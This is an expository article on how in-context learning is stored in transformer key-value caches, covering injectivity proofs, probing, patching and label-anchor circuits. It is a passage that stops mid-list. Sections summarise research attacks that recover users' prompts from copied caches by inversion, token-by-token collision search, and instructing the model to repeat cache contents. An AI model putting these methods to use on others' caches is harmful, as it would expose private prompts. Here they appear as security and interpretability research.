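# What in-context learning stores in transformer attention caches and how recall tests reveal it

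## What does a few-shot prompt leave in the key-value cache?

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to do a task from instructions or worked examples in its prompt, with its weights unchanged. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, gave the ability its name. The standard way to adapt a model to a task was then fine-tuning, which alters the weights by training on thousands of labelled examples or more. Their model GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, instead took its examples as plain text, typically between ten and a hundred of them, because that was what fitted into its window of 2,048 tokens. A small prompt of this kind is:

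> France: Paris; Japan: Tokyo; Peru: Lima; Kenya:

A capable model continues with "Nairobi". The three pairs are the demonstrations, and Kenya is the query, the new input that the model must answer. Together they make a few-shot prompt. Paris, Tokyo and Lima are label tokens, and the colons and semicolons are separators. The prompt contains neither "capital" nor "Nairobi", so the model has to get the relation from the pairs and the answer from its weights. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model given such a prompt learns a new task or recognises one it met in training. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) leans towards recognition and describes in-context learning as a way to activate knowledge from pre-training, which seems clearly right for capital cities.

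The model needs a record of the example pairs in the prompt while it answers. That record is the key-value cache, which stores vectors for every past token at every layer so that later tokens can attend to them. Whether the record is lossy depends on how a transformer fills and reads the cache, and on what "lossy" means.

### From text to keys and values

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, each an entry in a fixed vocabulary. If every name in the example is a single token, the prompt has fourteen tokens, plus a marker for the start of the text. The model then looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. In Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google DeepMind, this vector has 2,560 components.

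The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream at its position. Every layer reads from this stream and adds its output to it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the vector at any depth as the embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. Each layer adds the outputs of its attention heads, which move information between positions, and its multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately.

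Each head multiplies the normalised residual vector $\bar h$ by three learned matrices. Without the indices for layer and head, the formulas in Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, are:

$$q_p = \mathrm{RoPE}(\bar h_p W_q,\ p), \qquad k_j = \mathrm{RoPE}(\bar h_j W_k,\ j), \qquad v_j = \bar h_j W_v$$

Here $q_p$ is the attention query vector at position $p$ (no relation to the query Kenya), while $k_j$ and $v_j$ are the key and the value at position $j$. RoPE is a fixed rotation by angles that depend only on the position, and it is how word order enters the calculation. The head then compares the attention query vector with the keys and averages the values:

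$$\alpha_{pj} = \frac{\exp(q_p \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i \le p} \exp(q_p \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_p = \sum_{j \le p} \alpha_{pj}\, v_j$$

The number $d$ is the length of these vectors, 256 in Gemma 3 4B. The first formula, a softmax, turns the comparison scores into positive weights that add up to one. If a head at the last colon puts weight 0.7 on Lima and 0.3 on Tokyo, its output is 0.7 times Lima's value plus 0.3 times Tokyo's. Another learned matrix maps the outputs of all the heads back to the width of the residual stream, and the layer adds the result to the stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a vocabulary matrix and applies another softmax to get a probability for each possible next token.

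Both sums stop at $p$ because the causal mask lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The keys and values at Paris are therefore the same whatever tokens follow, while those at Tokyo can reflect the preceding pair. In the first layer, a key depends only on its own token and position. From the second layer on, the head computes it from a residual vector into which attention has mixed information from earlier tokens, so information from one demonstration can also be stored at later positions.

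### The only route to the answer

*From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026), a survey of cache management, describes two phases in serving a request. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt, many tokens in parallel, and writes each token's keys and values into the cache at every layer. Decoding begins once the model has produced its first output token. Each decoding step runs the network for only the newest token, comparing its query vectors with all the cached keys and adding its own keys and values to the cache. If "Nairobi" takes two tokens, the cache is one entry longer when the model chooses the second than when it chose the first.

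The equations also imply that the demonstrations can influence the answer only through cached keys and values. At the last position of the prompt, the colon after Kenya, the residual stream starts as the same embedding as for every other colon in the text. The MLPs add only functions of what that position already contains. Only attention brings in information from other positions, and it does so through $k_j$ and $v_j$. (RoPE also rotates queries and keys according to their positions, but the score depends only on the distance between them.) Replacing the earlier words, including Kenya, while holding their keys and values fixed would therefore leave the answer unchanged. The demonstrations can also act indirectly, because above the first layer Kenya's own keys and values come from a residual vector that has attended to the three pairs. The final colon could get information about the task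 from Kenya's position without giving Paris, Tokyo or Lima any attention weight.

Once the server finishes the answer and discards the cache, nothing from the demonstrations remains in the model. Its weights are unchanged, so a new prompt containing only "Kenya:" gets no benefit from the earlier one.

In practice, servers may keep the cache after a request ends. Li and colleagues describe a shift from freeing caches at the end of each request to managing them as separate objects that are often kept. Kept caches can be reused because two prompts with the same beginning produce identical keys and values for that beginning, as *Range* (2026), a paper on cache reuse, points out. A second request with the same three pairs followed by "Chile:" could reuse everything up to the last semicolon. This saves computation, but the reused keys and values are the same ones the second request would have produced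 from its own text.

The model also doesn't strictly need the cache as long as the text is available. Qasim and colleagues generated 30 tokens with each of six models, once with a cache and once by feeding in the entire sequence again at every step. Both methods produced the same tokens in all six models, but the runs without a cache took between 1.7 and 3.8 times as long. In those runs, the demonstrations still acted through keys and values, which the model recomputed at every step.

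### How much room the cache has

Li and colleagues give the size of a cache as

$$2 \times L \times H \times D \times S \times b$$

bytes, for $L$ layers, $H$ key-value heads, $D$ dimensions per head, $S$ tokens and $b$ bytes per number. The 2 is there because keys and values take up separate space. $H$ can be smaller than the number of attention heads, since in many current models several heads share one set of keys and values.

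For Gemma 3 4B, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, list 34 layers and 256 dimensions per head. Qasim and colleagues supply the other two figures, 4 key-value heads and 2 bytes per number:

$$2 \times 34 \times 4 \times 256 \times 2 = 139{,}264 \text{ bytes per token}$$

With a short instruction in front, the prompt about capitals would be around 30 tokens long, and its cache would take up about 4.2 MB (4,177,920 bytes for exactly 30 tokens). The formula needs a correction for long prompts in this model because five of every six layers attend only to the latest 1,024 tokens and can drop older entries, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). A 30-token prompt fits well within that window.

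The text itself needs far less storage. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* rounds the vocabulary to 262,000 entries, although one of its table captions gives 256,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use 262,144 ($2^{18}$), and *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) reports 262,208 rows in the released checkpoint. With any of these counts, identifying one token takes about 18 bits, so 30 tokens take about 540 bits, or 68 bytes, and the cache is about 62,000 times larger.

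Measured in bytes, the cache is a huge expansion of the prompt, although Magarshak (2026), in *Sequential KV Cache Compression via Probabilistic Language Tries*, says that it holds "the compressed representation of everything the model has processed". The same paper notes that with fixed weights and no randomness in the forward pass, the tokens fully determine the cache, so it contains no information beyond them. The 4.2 MB can therefore carry at most the 540 bits of the prompt, spread over about two million numbers. A prompt in fluent English carries even less, because a good model can predict much of each next token. Magarshak puts the remaining information at 3.3 to 4.3 bits per token on average. At that rate, the whole prompt carries about 16 bytes.

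So if the cache loses any of the demonstrations, shortage of space cannot be the reason. This is true of newer designs too. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes models that reuse keys as values in the layers with full-length attention, which cuts that part of the cache by 37.5%, but this is a small reduction compared with a factor of 62,000. The mapping from tokens to vectors could cause a loss if it sent two different prompts to the same cache. Information could also be lost when the cache is read, because each head receives only a weighted average. Engineers also have good reason to delete entries, because a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 40 GiB of cache for a prompt of 128,000 tokens, by Li and colleagues' calculation.

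### Three meanings of "lossy"

Calling the cache lossy can mean that the content of the demonstrations isn't stored, that it can't be retrieved, or that the model doesn't use it. The example prompt shows how much these claims differ.

Content is stored if the cache determines it, whether or not the model itself can recover it. If the cache would have contained different numbers had the third pair been "Peru: Cusco" instead of "Peru: Lima", then it stores the fact that the label was Lima. A person with the weights and enough computing time could in principle work out that label from the cache. Several proofs address whether distinct prompts always leave distinct caches.

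Content is retrievable if the model can output it when prompted. To test this, one could add a line to the prompt asking which city stood next to Peru. The model's own attention heads must then read the answer from the cache. A head that spreads its weight evenly over the three label tokens outputs the mean of their values. Later layers may be unable to recover from that mean which city went with which country, even though the cache stores the three values separately. Some heads are good at avoiding this, including induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it.

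"Peru: Lima" is a poor item for a recall test because a model whose weights already store the capital of Peru would output "Lima" with only the question in the cache. "Peru: Oslo" would be a better item because the weights don't supply that answer.

Content is used if it changes the answer to the task. If Cusco replaces Lima, the model will probably still answer Nairobi, since two of the three pairs still point to capitals. The third label was stored, and quite possibly retrievable, but it didn't affect the answer. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) found something similar on a larger scale in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, where random labels in the demonstrations barely lowered accuracy on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. But the effect depends on the replacement. If French, Japanese and Spanish replace the three cities, a competent model should name a language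 of Kenya. Together, the labels strongly affect which task the model does, though each one may matter very little. In work on task vectors, even a single vector from a few-shot run makes the model do the task on a prompt without demonstrations.

A model can retrieve or use content from the prompt only if the cache stores it, unless the model guesses correctly or already knows the content. Retrieval and use do not require each other. For example, a model could answer in capitals because its demonstrations were in capitals, yet fail to recite them. It could also recite them perfectly and ignore them when answering.

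### Probes and transplants

Much of the evidence comes from probes and patching. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a given fact from a model's internal vectors. In patching, researchers replace internal vectors from one prompt with those from another to see how the answer changes.

For the example, a researcher could train a probe on the caches of many similar prompts to tell whether Peru's label was Lima or Cusco. For a transplant, the researcher would run a second prompt with languages as labels, take its keys and values at the three label positions, and put them in the first prompt's cache. If the model then names a language for Kenya, those entries carry the task, and the model relies on them. Barez and colleagues define the effect as

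$$M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]}))$$

where $f$ is the model, $x$ the prompt, $S$ the set of components whose vectors the experimenter replaces, $\tilde h_S$ the replacements, and $M$ a score for the output. Here $M$ could be the model's score for "Nairobi" minus its score for "Swahili".

A linear probe can sometimes recover the right answer from a model's internal state even when the model answers wrongly. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave small models prompts that assign one word to a first key and another to a second, with filler after each, and then ask for the first key's word. With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B, an open model from Alibaba, often named the wrong word. On those trials, a linear probe on the last layer's residual stream identified the right word 74% of the time, against about 2% by chance. By the argument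 about routes above, the right word had already left the cache and reached the position of the answer. Karim and colleagues describe such information as available but not used. They measure available information as the mutual information between the right value and the internal state, and used information as the mutual information between the right value and the model's choice. Because their task tests recall, the unused information is, in the terms above, stored but not retrieved. The prompts were synthetic and the models had only two to three billion parameters, so the 74% rate is weak evidence about larger systems.

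The reverse mistake is to take a successful probe as proof that the model relies on the fact. The fact may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that a probe on Qwen3 14B could often recover the broader category to which a word belongs, but the directions it found in the vectors had only weak control over the words the model predicted. Ravichander and colleagues showed in 2021 that probes can score well on properties a model does not need for its task (cited in *Before the Choice*, 2026). A powerful enough probe may even compute the property itself, or fit noise. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend using simple probes and comparing them with probes trained on random labels.

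A null result from either tool does not show that the information is absent. A probe may fail because it is too weak for the form in which the model encodes the fact. A transplant may change nothing because it missed a second copy. The causal mask lets later tokens attend to earlier ones, so information from "Lima" could also be stored at the semicolon after it or at "Kenya".

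## Is any of the prompt lost on its way into the cache?

A failed probe can't settle whether the cache stores a fact, but the transformer's equations give us another way to find out. If no two prompts can produce the same cache, then the cache stores the whole prompt, and a failed probe has missed information that is there.

### What goes into a key and a value

The cache can't contain more than the prompt, and Qasim and colleagues make the same point one layer at a time. In the formulas for a key and a value, the only ingredient that varies with the text is $\bar h$, the normalised residual vector at the same position. Anyone who had kept that vector could throw the key and value away and compute them again. In the notation of information theory, with $\ell$ for the layer,

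$$H(K^{(\ell)}, V^{(\ell)} \mid h^{(\ell)}) = 0,$$

which means that a layer's residual vectors leave no uncertainty about its keys and values. In six models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters, the recomputed entries matched the cached ones bit for bit, with one exception.

The exception is keys in sliding-window layers, which attend only to recent tokens. According to Qasim and colleagues, the rotation in these layers depends on a token's position within the window. If the window starts at offset $w$, the model rotates the key at position $j$ by the angle for $j-w$, so a reconstruction that uses $j$ produces the wrong key. This affects 29 of the 34 layers in Gemma 3 4B. Values are not rotated, so their reconstruction is correct in every layer. The reconstruction lacks only a position number, which is unrelated to the content of the text.

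Qasim and colleagues use these identities to save memory. For each token in Gemma 3 4B, their scheme stores one 5 KB residual vector instead of 136 KB of keys and values. As Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make clear in *AnchorKV*, the keys and values of all 34 layers can't be read directly from this one vector. The identities give a layer's keys and values only from the residual vectors that enter that layer, so getting those of a deeper layer requires running the layers in between.

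In their example, a model has eight layers, and the server keeps the vectors that enter layers 1 and 5 for every token of the prompt. The server projects the first set of vectors to get the keys and values of layer 1. It then runs all of layer 1, including attention and the MLP, on the whole prompt to get the input to layer 2, projects again, and continues up to layer 4. For layer 5 it loads the second set of stored vectors and repeats the process through layer 8. It runs six complete layers, since it never needs the outputs of layers 4 and 8. In tests on 12 models, the rebuilt caches were identical to the originals.

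If the server keeps only the vectors that enter layer 1, it is keeping the token embeddings and could store the token IDs instead. Rebuilding the cache then means running prefill again.

*AnchorKV* also compares the size of a residual vector with the size of the key and value computed from it. In Gemma 3 4B, the residual vector has 2,560 components, while one layer's keys and values for a token have 2,048 in total. A linear map from 2,560 dimensions to 2,048 loses at least 512 independent directions, so a residual vector could change along any of them without changing the key or the value. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cache entry is only half as wide as the residual vector. Computing the cache entry can therefore discard information about an arbitrary residual vector, but whether it discards anything about the prompt depends on which vectors prompts produce.

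### A lookup table for the first layer

In the first layer, a value can identify its token even though it doesn't determine a general 2,560-dimensional vector. The residual vector there is the token's embedding, and Gemma 3 4B has only about 262,000 embeddings. Similarly, if a limited number of points in a room cast shadows on a wall, two shadows will hardly ever coincide exactly, even though infinitely many positions in the room would cast a shadow on the same spot.

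One can identify the token by computing the first-layer value for every vocabulary entry and finding the one that matches the cached value. Keys also work once the position is known.

Kvedaras and Rasymas (2026), in *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models*, built such a table with 163,840 rows for Kimi-VL, a model that caches one compressed vector per token and layer instead of separate keys and values. They wanted to convert its cache into a second model's format so that the second model could continue a conversation without rereading it. When they converted the cache with linear maps alone, the second model recalled a six-digit access code from a long prompt in only 9 of 100 trials, although it got about 60% of the digits right. When the translator also looked up each token in the table, the second model recalled the code in 99 of 100 trials. Kimi-VL's cache had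 contained the code, but the linear maps had not preserved it precisely.

If a cache keeps its first layer, we can check whether it stores the prompt's tokens by comparing every pair of rows in the table of first-layer keys and values for the vocabulary. Gemma's vocabulary has about 34 billion pairs. A token's identity could be lost only if another token had the same first-layer key and value, for instance because their embeddings were identical.

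Some caches don't keep that layer for every token. Gemma 3's first layers have sliding windows and can drop entries more than 1,024 tokens old. Kimi-Linear, the second model in the translation experiment, starts with a linear-attention layer, which summarises the whole prompt in a fixed-size matrix instead of keeping an entry for each token. In such models, a token from early in a long prompt has to be recovered from deeper layers, where each vector already mixes information from many tokens.

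### The injectivity theorem

Deeper layers keep prompts apart as well, according to a proof by Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*. It concerns a single vector, $r(s;\theta)$, the final-layer vector at the last position of prompt $s$ in a model with weights $\theta$. After $T$ steps of training, with probability one,

$$s \neq s' \implies r(s;\theta_T) \neq r(s';\theta_T)$$

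for all prompts up to the maximum length. Mathematicians call a function injective if it never sends two inputs to the same output.

The theorem is about final vectors, but the same result follows for caches. If two different prompts left identical caches, appending the same token to both would produce identical final vectors, because that token would attend to the same keys and values at every layer. The theorem rules this out. A prompt with "Peru: Lima" and one with "Peru: Cusco" therefore leave different caches. They also give different vectors at the colon after Kenya, even if the model answers "Nairobi" both times.

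The theorem concerns the function from prompts to vectors, which maps a finite, if enormous, set of prompts into a continuous space. It can seem wrong because parts of a transformer do merge different inputs. The usual normalisation step, for example, gives the same result for a vector and for its double. A blog post with the same title as the paper, *Language models are injective and hence invertible*, attributes the surprise to thinking of a model as a function from vectors to vectors or from text to text. As a function from text to text, a model is many-to-one, since many different prompts have the answer "Nairobi".

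The theorem assumes a decoder-only transformer with causal attention, at least one attention head per layer, a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. The initial weights must be drawn at random from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian. Training must consist of a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. All components must be real-analytic, meaning that near every point they equal a convergent power series. Softmax, GELU activations and normalisation with a small positive constant in the denominator qualify.

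For the proof, fix two different prompts and let the weights vary. The squared distance between their final vectors,

$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2,$$

is then a real-analytic function of the weights. Such a function can't be zero throughout a region unless it is zero everywhere. The sine function, for example, is zero only at isolated points. In the space of all weights, the settings at which the two prompts collide form something like a thin sheet, with no volume, provided there is at least one setting at which they don't collide.

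Nikolaou and colleagues construct such a setting by hand. If the prompts differ in their last token or in length, they switch off the layers, so that the final vector is the last token's embedding plus its position embedding. If the prompts have the same length and last token but differ earlier, they set one attention head so that the last position attends almost entirely to the first mismatch and copies the token there. In both cases the two vectors differ. Random initial weights have zero probability of landing in a set with no volume, and since there are finitely many pairs of prompts, this holds for all pairs at once.

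Gradient descent has zero probability of moving the weights onto the thin sheet in any finite number of steps. One step maps $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta)$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\mathcal{L}$ the training loss. This map is also real-analytic, and the determinant of its matrix of derivatives is nonzero except on a set without volume. A step therefore can't flatten a region of weight space with volume into one without. The weights still have a density after each step, so the probability of a collision stays zero. An earlier proof by Sutter and colleagues, which Nikolaou and colleagues cite, covered only models at random initialisation, and only the vectors at all positions taken together.

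"With probability one" refers to the random draw of the initial weights, not to the share of prompts that are distinguishable. A particular trained model is either injective or not, and by the theorem, the probability of getting one that isn't is zero. Someone could still deliberately build a model with collisions, for instance by giving two vocabulary entries identical embeddings.

The theorem covers gradient descent on single examples, batches and the full dataset. Developers usually train large models with variants of Adam, an algorithm whose steps also depend on running averages of past gradients, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover those models. A longer proof could probably close this gap. The theorem's use of real numbers is a more serious limitation.

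### Real numbers and stored numbers

A computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits, often 16, so a real model has a finite number of possible weight settings. A finite set has no volume either, so strictly speaking, every model that has ever run on a computer belongs to the kind of set that the theorem excludes. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, by Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, stresses that the vectors are limited in the same way, since transformers have finite precision and operate on a finite number of bits.

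Some prompts must share the same single final vector, because there are more possible prompts than possible vectors. In Gemma 3 4B, this vector has 2,560 components of 16 bits each, so it can take at most $2^{40{,}960}$ different values. Each prompt token has $2^{18}$ possibilities, so there are $2^{40{,}968}$ prompts of 2,276 tokens. Most of these are gibberish, but fluent English carries around four bits per token, so even fluent prompts outnumber the possible vectors beyond roughly 10,000 tokens. Gemma 3 4B accepts up to 128,000.

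This argument doesn't apply to the cache, because the cache grows with the prompt. Each 18-bit token adds 139,264 bytes. Rounding could still make the caches of two different prompts identical, but the cache has enough bits that this isn't inevitable.

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, a mixed text collection and Python code, and compared the last-position vectors of all 5 billion pairs. No two vectors were closer than the collision threshold of $10^{-6}$. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 after the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 at the end. This is a weak test, because most random prompts have little in common.

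In a harder test, the team took the ten prompts whose vectors were closest to another prompt's, appended each token in the vocabulary in turn, and compared the results. They again found no collisions. They report more than 343 billion pairs for each of two models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 3 1B. That number fits Gemma if they compared continuations of the same prompt, but the same calculation gives only about 13 billion for GPT-2, which has a smaller vocabulary.

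Rounding a vector of length 1 to bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, can move it by up to about 0.004, which is more than the 0.001 that separated the closest pair in Llama's first layer. Whether rounding would merge that pair depends on how long the vectors are and which components differ. A threshold of $10^{-6}$ doesn't answer this, because it only tests whether vectors are equal within a tiny tolerance. Two vectors can differ by more than that and still be too close to distinguish when the inputs are noisy or rounded.

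Nikolaou and colleagues repeated the search with weights stored in 8 and 4 bits and again found no collisions. The smallest distances grew by factors between 1.5 and 5.2. (They write that the distances more than doubled, which is true in four of the six cases for which they give a full-precision figure.) But this test rounds the weights, and the vectors the model computes with them can keep their usual precision, so the test gives little information about a server that compresses the cache itself to 4 bits.

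In models with linear attention, rounding the stored state measurably changes the predictions. When Kvedaras and Rasymas rounded Kimi-Linear's fixed-size states from 32 to 16 bits, its next-token predictions shifted by a KL divergence of 0.045. For comparison, the best caches they translated from a different model for use in Kimi-Linear were off by about 0.08.

### Recovering a prompt token by token

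Injectivity means that only one prompt fits a given set of vectors. It doesn't provide a way to find that prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues do so with an algorithm called SIPIT, which needs the model's weights and the vectors at every position of one layer. It works from left to right:

1. Pick a candidate token for the first position and run it through the model up to the chosen layer.
2. Compare the resulting vector with the recorded one. If they match within a small tolerance, accept the token. Otherwise try the next candidate.
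3. Move to the next position and test candidates there in the same way, with the tokens recovered so far in front of them.
4. Stop at the last recorded position.

The causal mask makes this possible, because the vector at each position depends only on the token there and the ones before it. Once SIPIT has recovered "France: Paris; Japan:", it only has to find the one token that reproduces the next vector. For the fourteen-token example prompt about capitals, the worst case takes 14 × 262,144 trials, or about 3.7 million. Guessing the whole prompt at once would mean searching $2^{252}$ possibilities.

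A second theorem specifies how much noise the algorithm tolerates. For a given prefix $\pi$, let $\Delta_\pi$ be the smallest distance between the vectors that any two different next tokens would produce. SIPIT finds the right token as long as the recorded vector is off by less than $\Delta_\pi/2$. $\Delta_\pi$ is more useful than knowing only that no two vectors collide, because recovery from noisy vectors depends on how far apart they are.

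SIPIT speeds up the search by using gradients to decide which candidates to try first. It was tested in GPT-2 Small on 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, and ten of the prompts were random strings. It recovered every token and took 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying candidates in random order also recovered every token but took over an hour. In both Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with 4-bit weights, SIPIT recovered all 50 test prompts of ten tokens after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token.

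All these results use vectors from every position. According to the theorem, the last vector alone identifies the prompt in real-number arithmetic, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for that case to future work.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried a different search on GPT-2 Small. For each position, they adjusted a continuous vector until the model turned it into the recorded final-layer vector. They then took the real tokens nearest to the adjusted vector and checked them by running them through the model. With up to 2,000 candidates per position, they recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts completely. With up to 10,000 candidates and twice as many optimisation steps, they recovered 97.5%.

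On a set of 100 prompts, this method recovered 73 with the first setting and 96 with the second. SIPIT recovered all 100, so the missing prompts were still in the vectors. The failures were mostly on the most common English words and punctuation marks, such as "the", "and" and the comma. Their embeddings lie so close to those of other tokens that a tiny error can make the method choose the wrong token. Names, digits and technical terms were recovered almost perfectly. In a few-shot prompt, this method would probably recover label tokens such as Lima more reliably than the separators.

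Comparing the vectors computed from the recovered text with the recorded ones also shows whether the method has failed. If every token is right, the two sets match almost exactly. After one wrong token, the mismatch spreads to all later positions, and by the end of the prompt it is around ten orders of magnitude larger.

### Starting from keys and values

SIPIT and a related gradient-based method start from residual vectors, which servers don't normally keep. In *Shadow in the Cache*, Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) worked from keys and values instead. They studied what could leak if someone copied a cache, and tested their methods on 1,000 real chatbot conversations.

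The inversion attack undoes the rotation, multiplies by the inverse of the projection matrix and compares the result with the vocabulary's embeddings. On the first layer of LLaMA-7B, an older model whose projection matrices are square, the recovered text was practically identical to the original. In deeper layers the attack produced noise, because the recovered residual vector no longer resembles any single token's embedding. It also failed on the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, where the matrices aren't square and have no inverse, so the loss of directions described above does defeat this method. Llama 3.2 1B was an exception, because an approximate inverse was good enough.

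The collision attack searches for the prompt instead of inverting the cache. Like SIPIT, it tries candidate tokens from left to right, computes their keys and values with its own copy of the model, and keeps the candidate that comes closest to the copied cache. It needs only one layer of the cache, at any depth. Luo and colleagues scored the recovered text with BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning that is 1 for identical texts. Across five models, a basic version scored between 0.449 and 0.918, depending on the model and layer. A version first calibrated on known text, to estimate how close a match to expect, scored at least 0.983 in every tested layer of those models.

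The caches were the same for both versions of the attack. The basic attack scored 0.449 on the first layer of LLaMA-7B because it sometimes accepted a wrong token, which made the prefix wrong for all later tokens. With the better acceptance rule, the attack scored 1.000 on the same layer. A middling recovery score therefore doesn't reliably show how much of the prompt survived, since it can come from a cache that stores every token.

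The attack depends on having the right weights. Luo and colleagues attacked the cache of a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B using the original model's weights. The improved attack scored 0.894 on the first layer but only 0.258 on the middle one, worse than the basic attack's 0.492. They describe the attack as highly effective in this setting, which seems too generous for the middle layer. When they used LLaMA-7B's weights against LLaMA-2-7B's cache, all scores were below 0.1. The cache stores the prompt in a form specific to one set of weights and is close to unreadable without them.

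(Luo and colleagues also tested a third attack, in which the model itself gets an instruction to repeat the contents of the copied cache. That is a test of what the model can retrieve.)

### Weaker readers

A search that tries thousands of tokens per position is a very powerful way to recover a prompt from the cache. Kvedaras and Rasymas used a much simpler method. For each layer, they fitted a linear map from the cached vector at a position to the embedding of the token there, then picked the token in the whole vocabulary whose embedding was nearest to the map's output. The map's only input is the vector from one position in one layer, without the preceding text.

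In the first layer of Kimi-VL, this method identified every test token, including tokens absent from the data used to fit the map. Accuracy was 97.5% and 93.4% in the next two layers. Across all layers of all the models tested, accuracy was typically between 50% and 80%. It dipped in the middle layers but was at least 20% in every layer. Random guessing would be right less than once in 100,000 attempts. Luo and colleagues' basic collision attack also did worst in the middle layer in four of the five models when it used the correct weights.

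So deeper cache entries still contain much information about their own token in a simple linear form, in addition to any information from the context. Kvedaras and Rasymas rightly call their figures lower bounds, because a better decoder could only match or improve on them. The shortfall from 100% accuracy reflects how the vectors encode the token at least as much as any loss of information.

Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, tested reconstruction from far less information. He froze a small language model, attached a second network of similar size, and trained that network to reconstruct a 512-token text from only the frozen model's final-layer vector at the last position. It got 5.0% of the tokens right, compared with 4.7% when the frozen model was untrained and had random weights.

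The theorem and this experiment seem to contradict each other. According to the theorem, the last vector identifies the entire prompt, yet a trained decoder learned almost nothing from that vector. Badger accepts that a model almost certainly gives distinct vectors to distinct texts in any finite collection, but he thinks this guarantees very little. He prefers to call a model invertible only if someone can find the inverse with a reasonable amount of computing, which he sets at about 24 hours on one H100, a data-centre chip.

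The size of the vector was only part of the problem. When Badger trained a model of the same type to reproduce its input, the decoder could recover 43% of 512 tokens from the single vector, and 95% when the text was half as long. Training a model to predict the next token does little to make it pack the whole text into its last vector, because it can attend to the earlier positions. The cache keeps those positions, so Badger's result is not evidence that the cache loses anything. But it does show that an injective mapping may not make the text recoverable in practice, because the last vectors of two texts may differ by too little for any feasible decoder to tell them apart.

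Nikolaou and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from their theorem, that if probes or inversion methods fail, "it is not because the information is missing". This is very probably right for a complete cache at normal precision, and the lookup table for the first layer supports it without any theorem. But the counting argument shows that it can't hold in general for one vector at the end of a long prompt, and Badger's experiment suggests that practical recovery can fail well before the limit given by that argument.

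The successful methods all work differently from the model. SIPIT and the collision attack can test thousands of guesses against each position and keep the one that fits. At the colon after Kenya, the model makes a single pass through its layers, and each attention head gets one weighted average of the cached values. An outside search can recover "Lima" from the cache, but that doesn't show whether any head can.

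## Which cached positions carry the demonstrations?

In the prompt about capitals, the information from "Peru: Lima" that the model uses at the final colon could be stored at Peru, at Lima, at the colon between them or at a later token. To find out which positions matter, researchers cut or alter the attention between particular tokens and check whether the answer changes. Most of the evidence points to the label tokens. Researchers agree less on whether the separators also matter and how much of a demonstration's information the label tokens carry.

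### Label tokens as anchors

In *Label Words are Anchors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed that label tokens gather information from the text before them in the shallow layers, and that the last position reads it from them in the deep layers. They tested this on four text classification tasks with two older models, GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). In one task, the prompt contained a positive and a negative film review, each followed by "Sentiment:" and its label, and then a third review for the model to label.

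They first calculated a saliency score for every pair of positions in each layer:

$$I_l = \left| \sum_h A_{h,l} \odot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{h,l}} \right|$$

Here $A_{h,l}$ is the table of attention weights of head $h$ in layer $l$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on the right answer, and $\odot$ multiplies the two tables entry by entry. A pair of positions scores high if one attends strongly to the other and the loss is sensitive to that attention weight. The label tokens' attention to the preceding text scored high in the shallow layers, while the last position's attention to the label tokens dominated in the deep layers.

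A gradient only estimates what would happen if the attention changed, so Wang and colleagues also blocked the label tokens from attending to anything before them, either in the first five layers or in the last five. Blocking attention in the first five layers changed many predictions, but blocking it in the last five made almost no difference. Doing the same to random other words had little effect in either set of layers.

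Another test deleted the reviews from the demonstrations and kept only the vectors that the model had already computed for the labels and for formatting such as "Sentiment:". GPT-J's average accuracy fell only from 56.8% to 55.6%. When the model got the labels and formatting as plain text, without the reviews, accuracy was 40.8%. The kept vectors must therefore have contained information from the deleted reviews.

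But the test kept the labels and the colons in front of them together, so it doesn't show which held the reviews' content. The label vectors alone weren't enough, because without the formatting the model tended to continue with common words such as "the". Other words also held a good deal of the content, since GPT-J still reached 52.3% with the formatting and the best of 20 random selections of non-label words. The models were also weak. GPT2-XL got 15% on a task with four emotions, where guessing would get 25%, so some of this evidence describes how a model processes demonstrations while failing at the task.

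### A three-step circuit for classification

Cho, Kato and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, gave the separator in front of each label a definite job. They studied Llama 3 and Falcon models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and proposed a circuit, meaning a set of connections that together do the task. For the film reviews, it works as follows:

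1. The model encodes each review in the residual stream at the colon after "sentiment".
2. The label token attends to that colon and merges the encoding with its own identity as "positive" or "negative".
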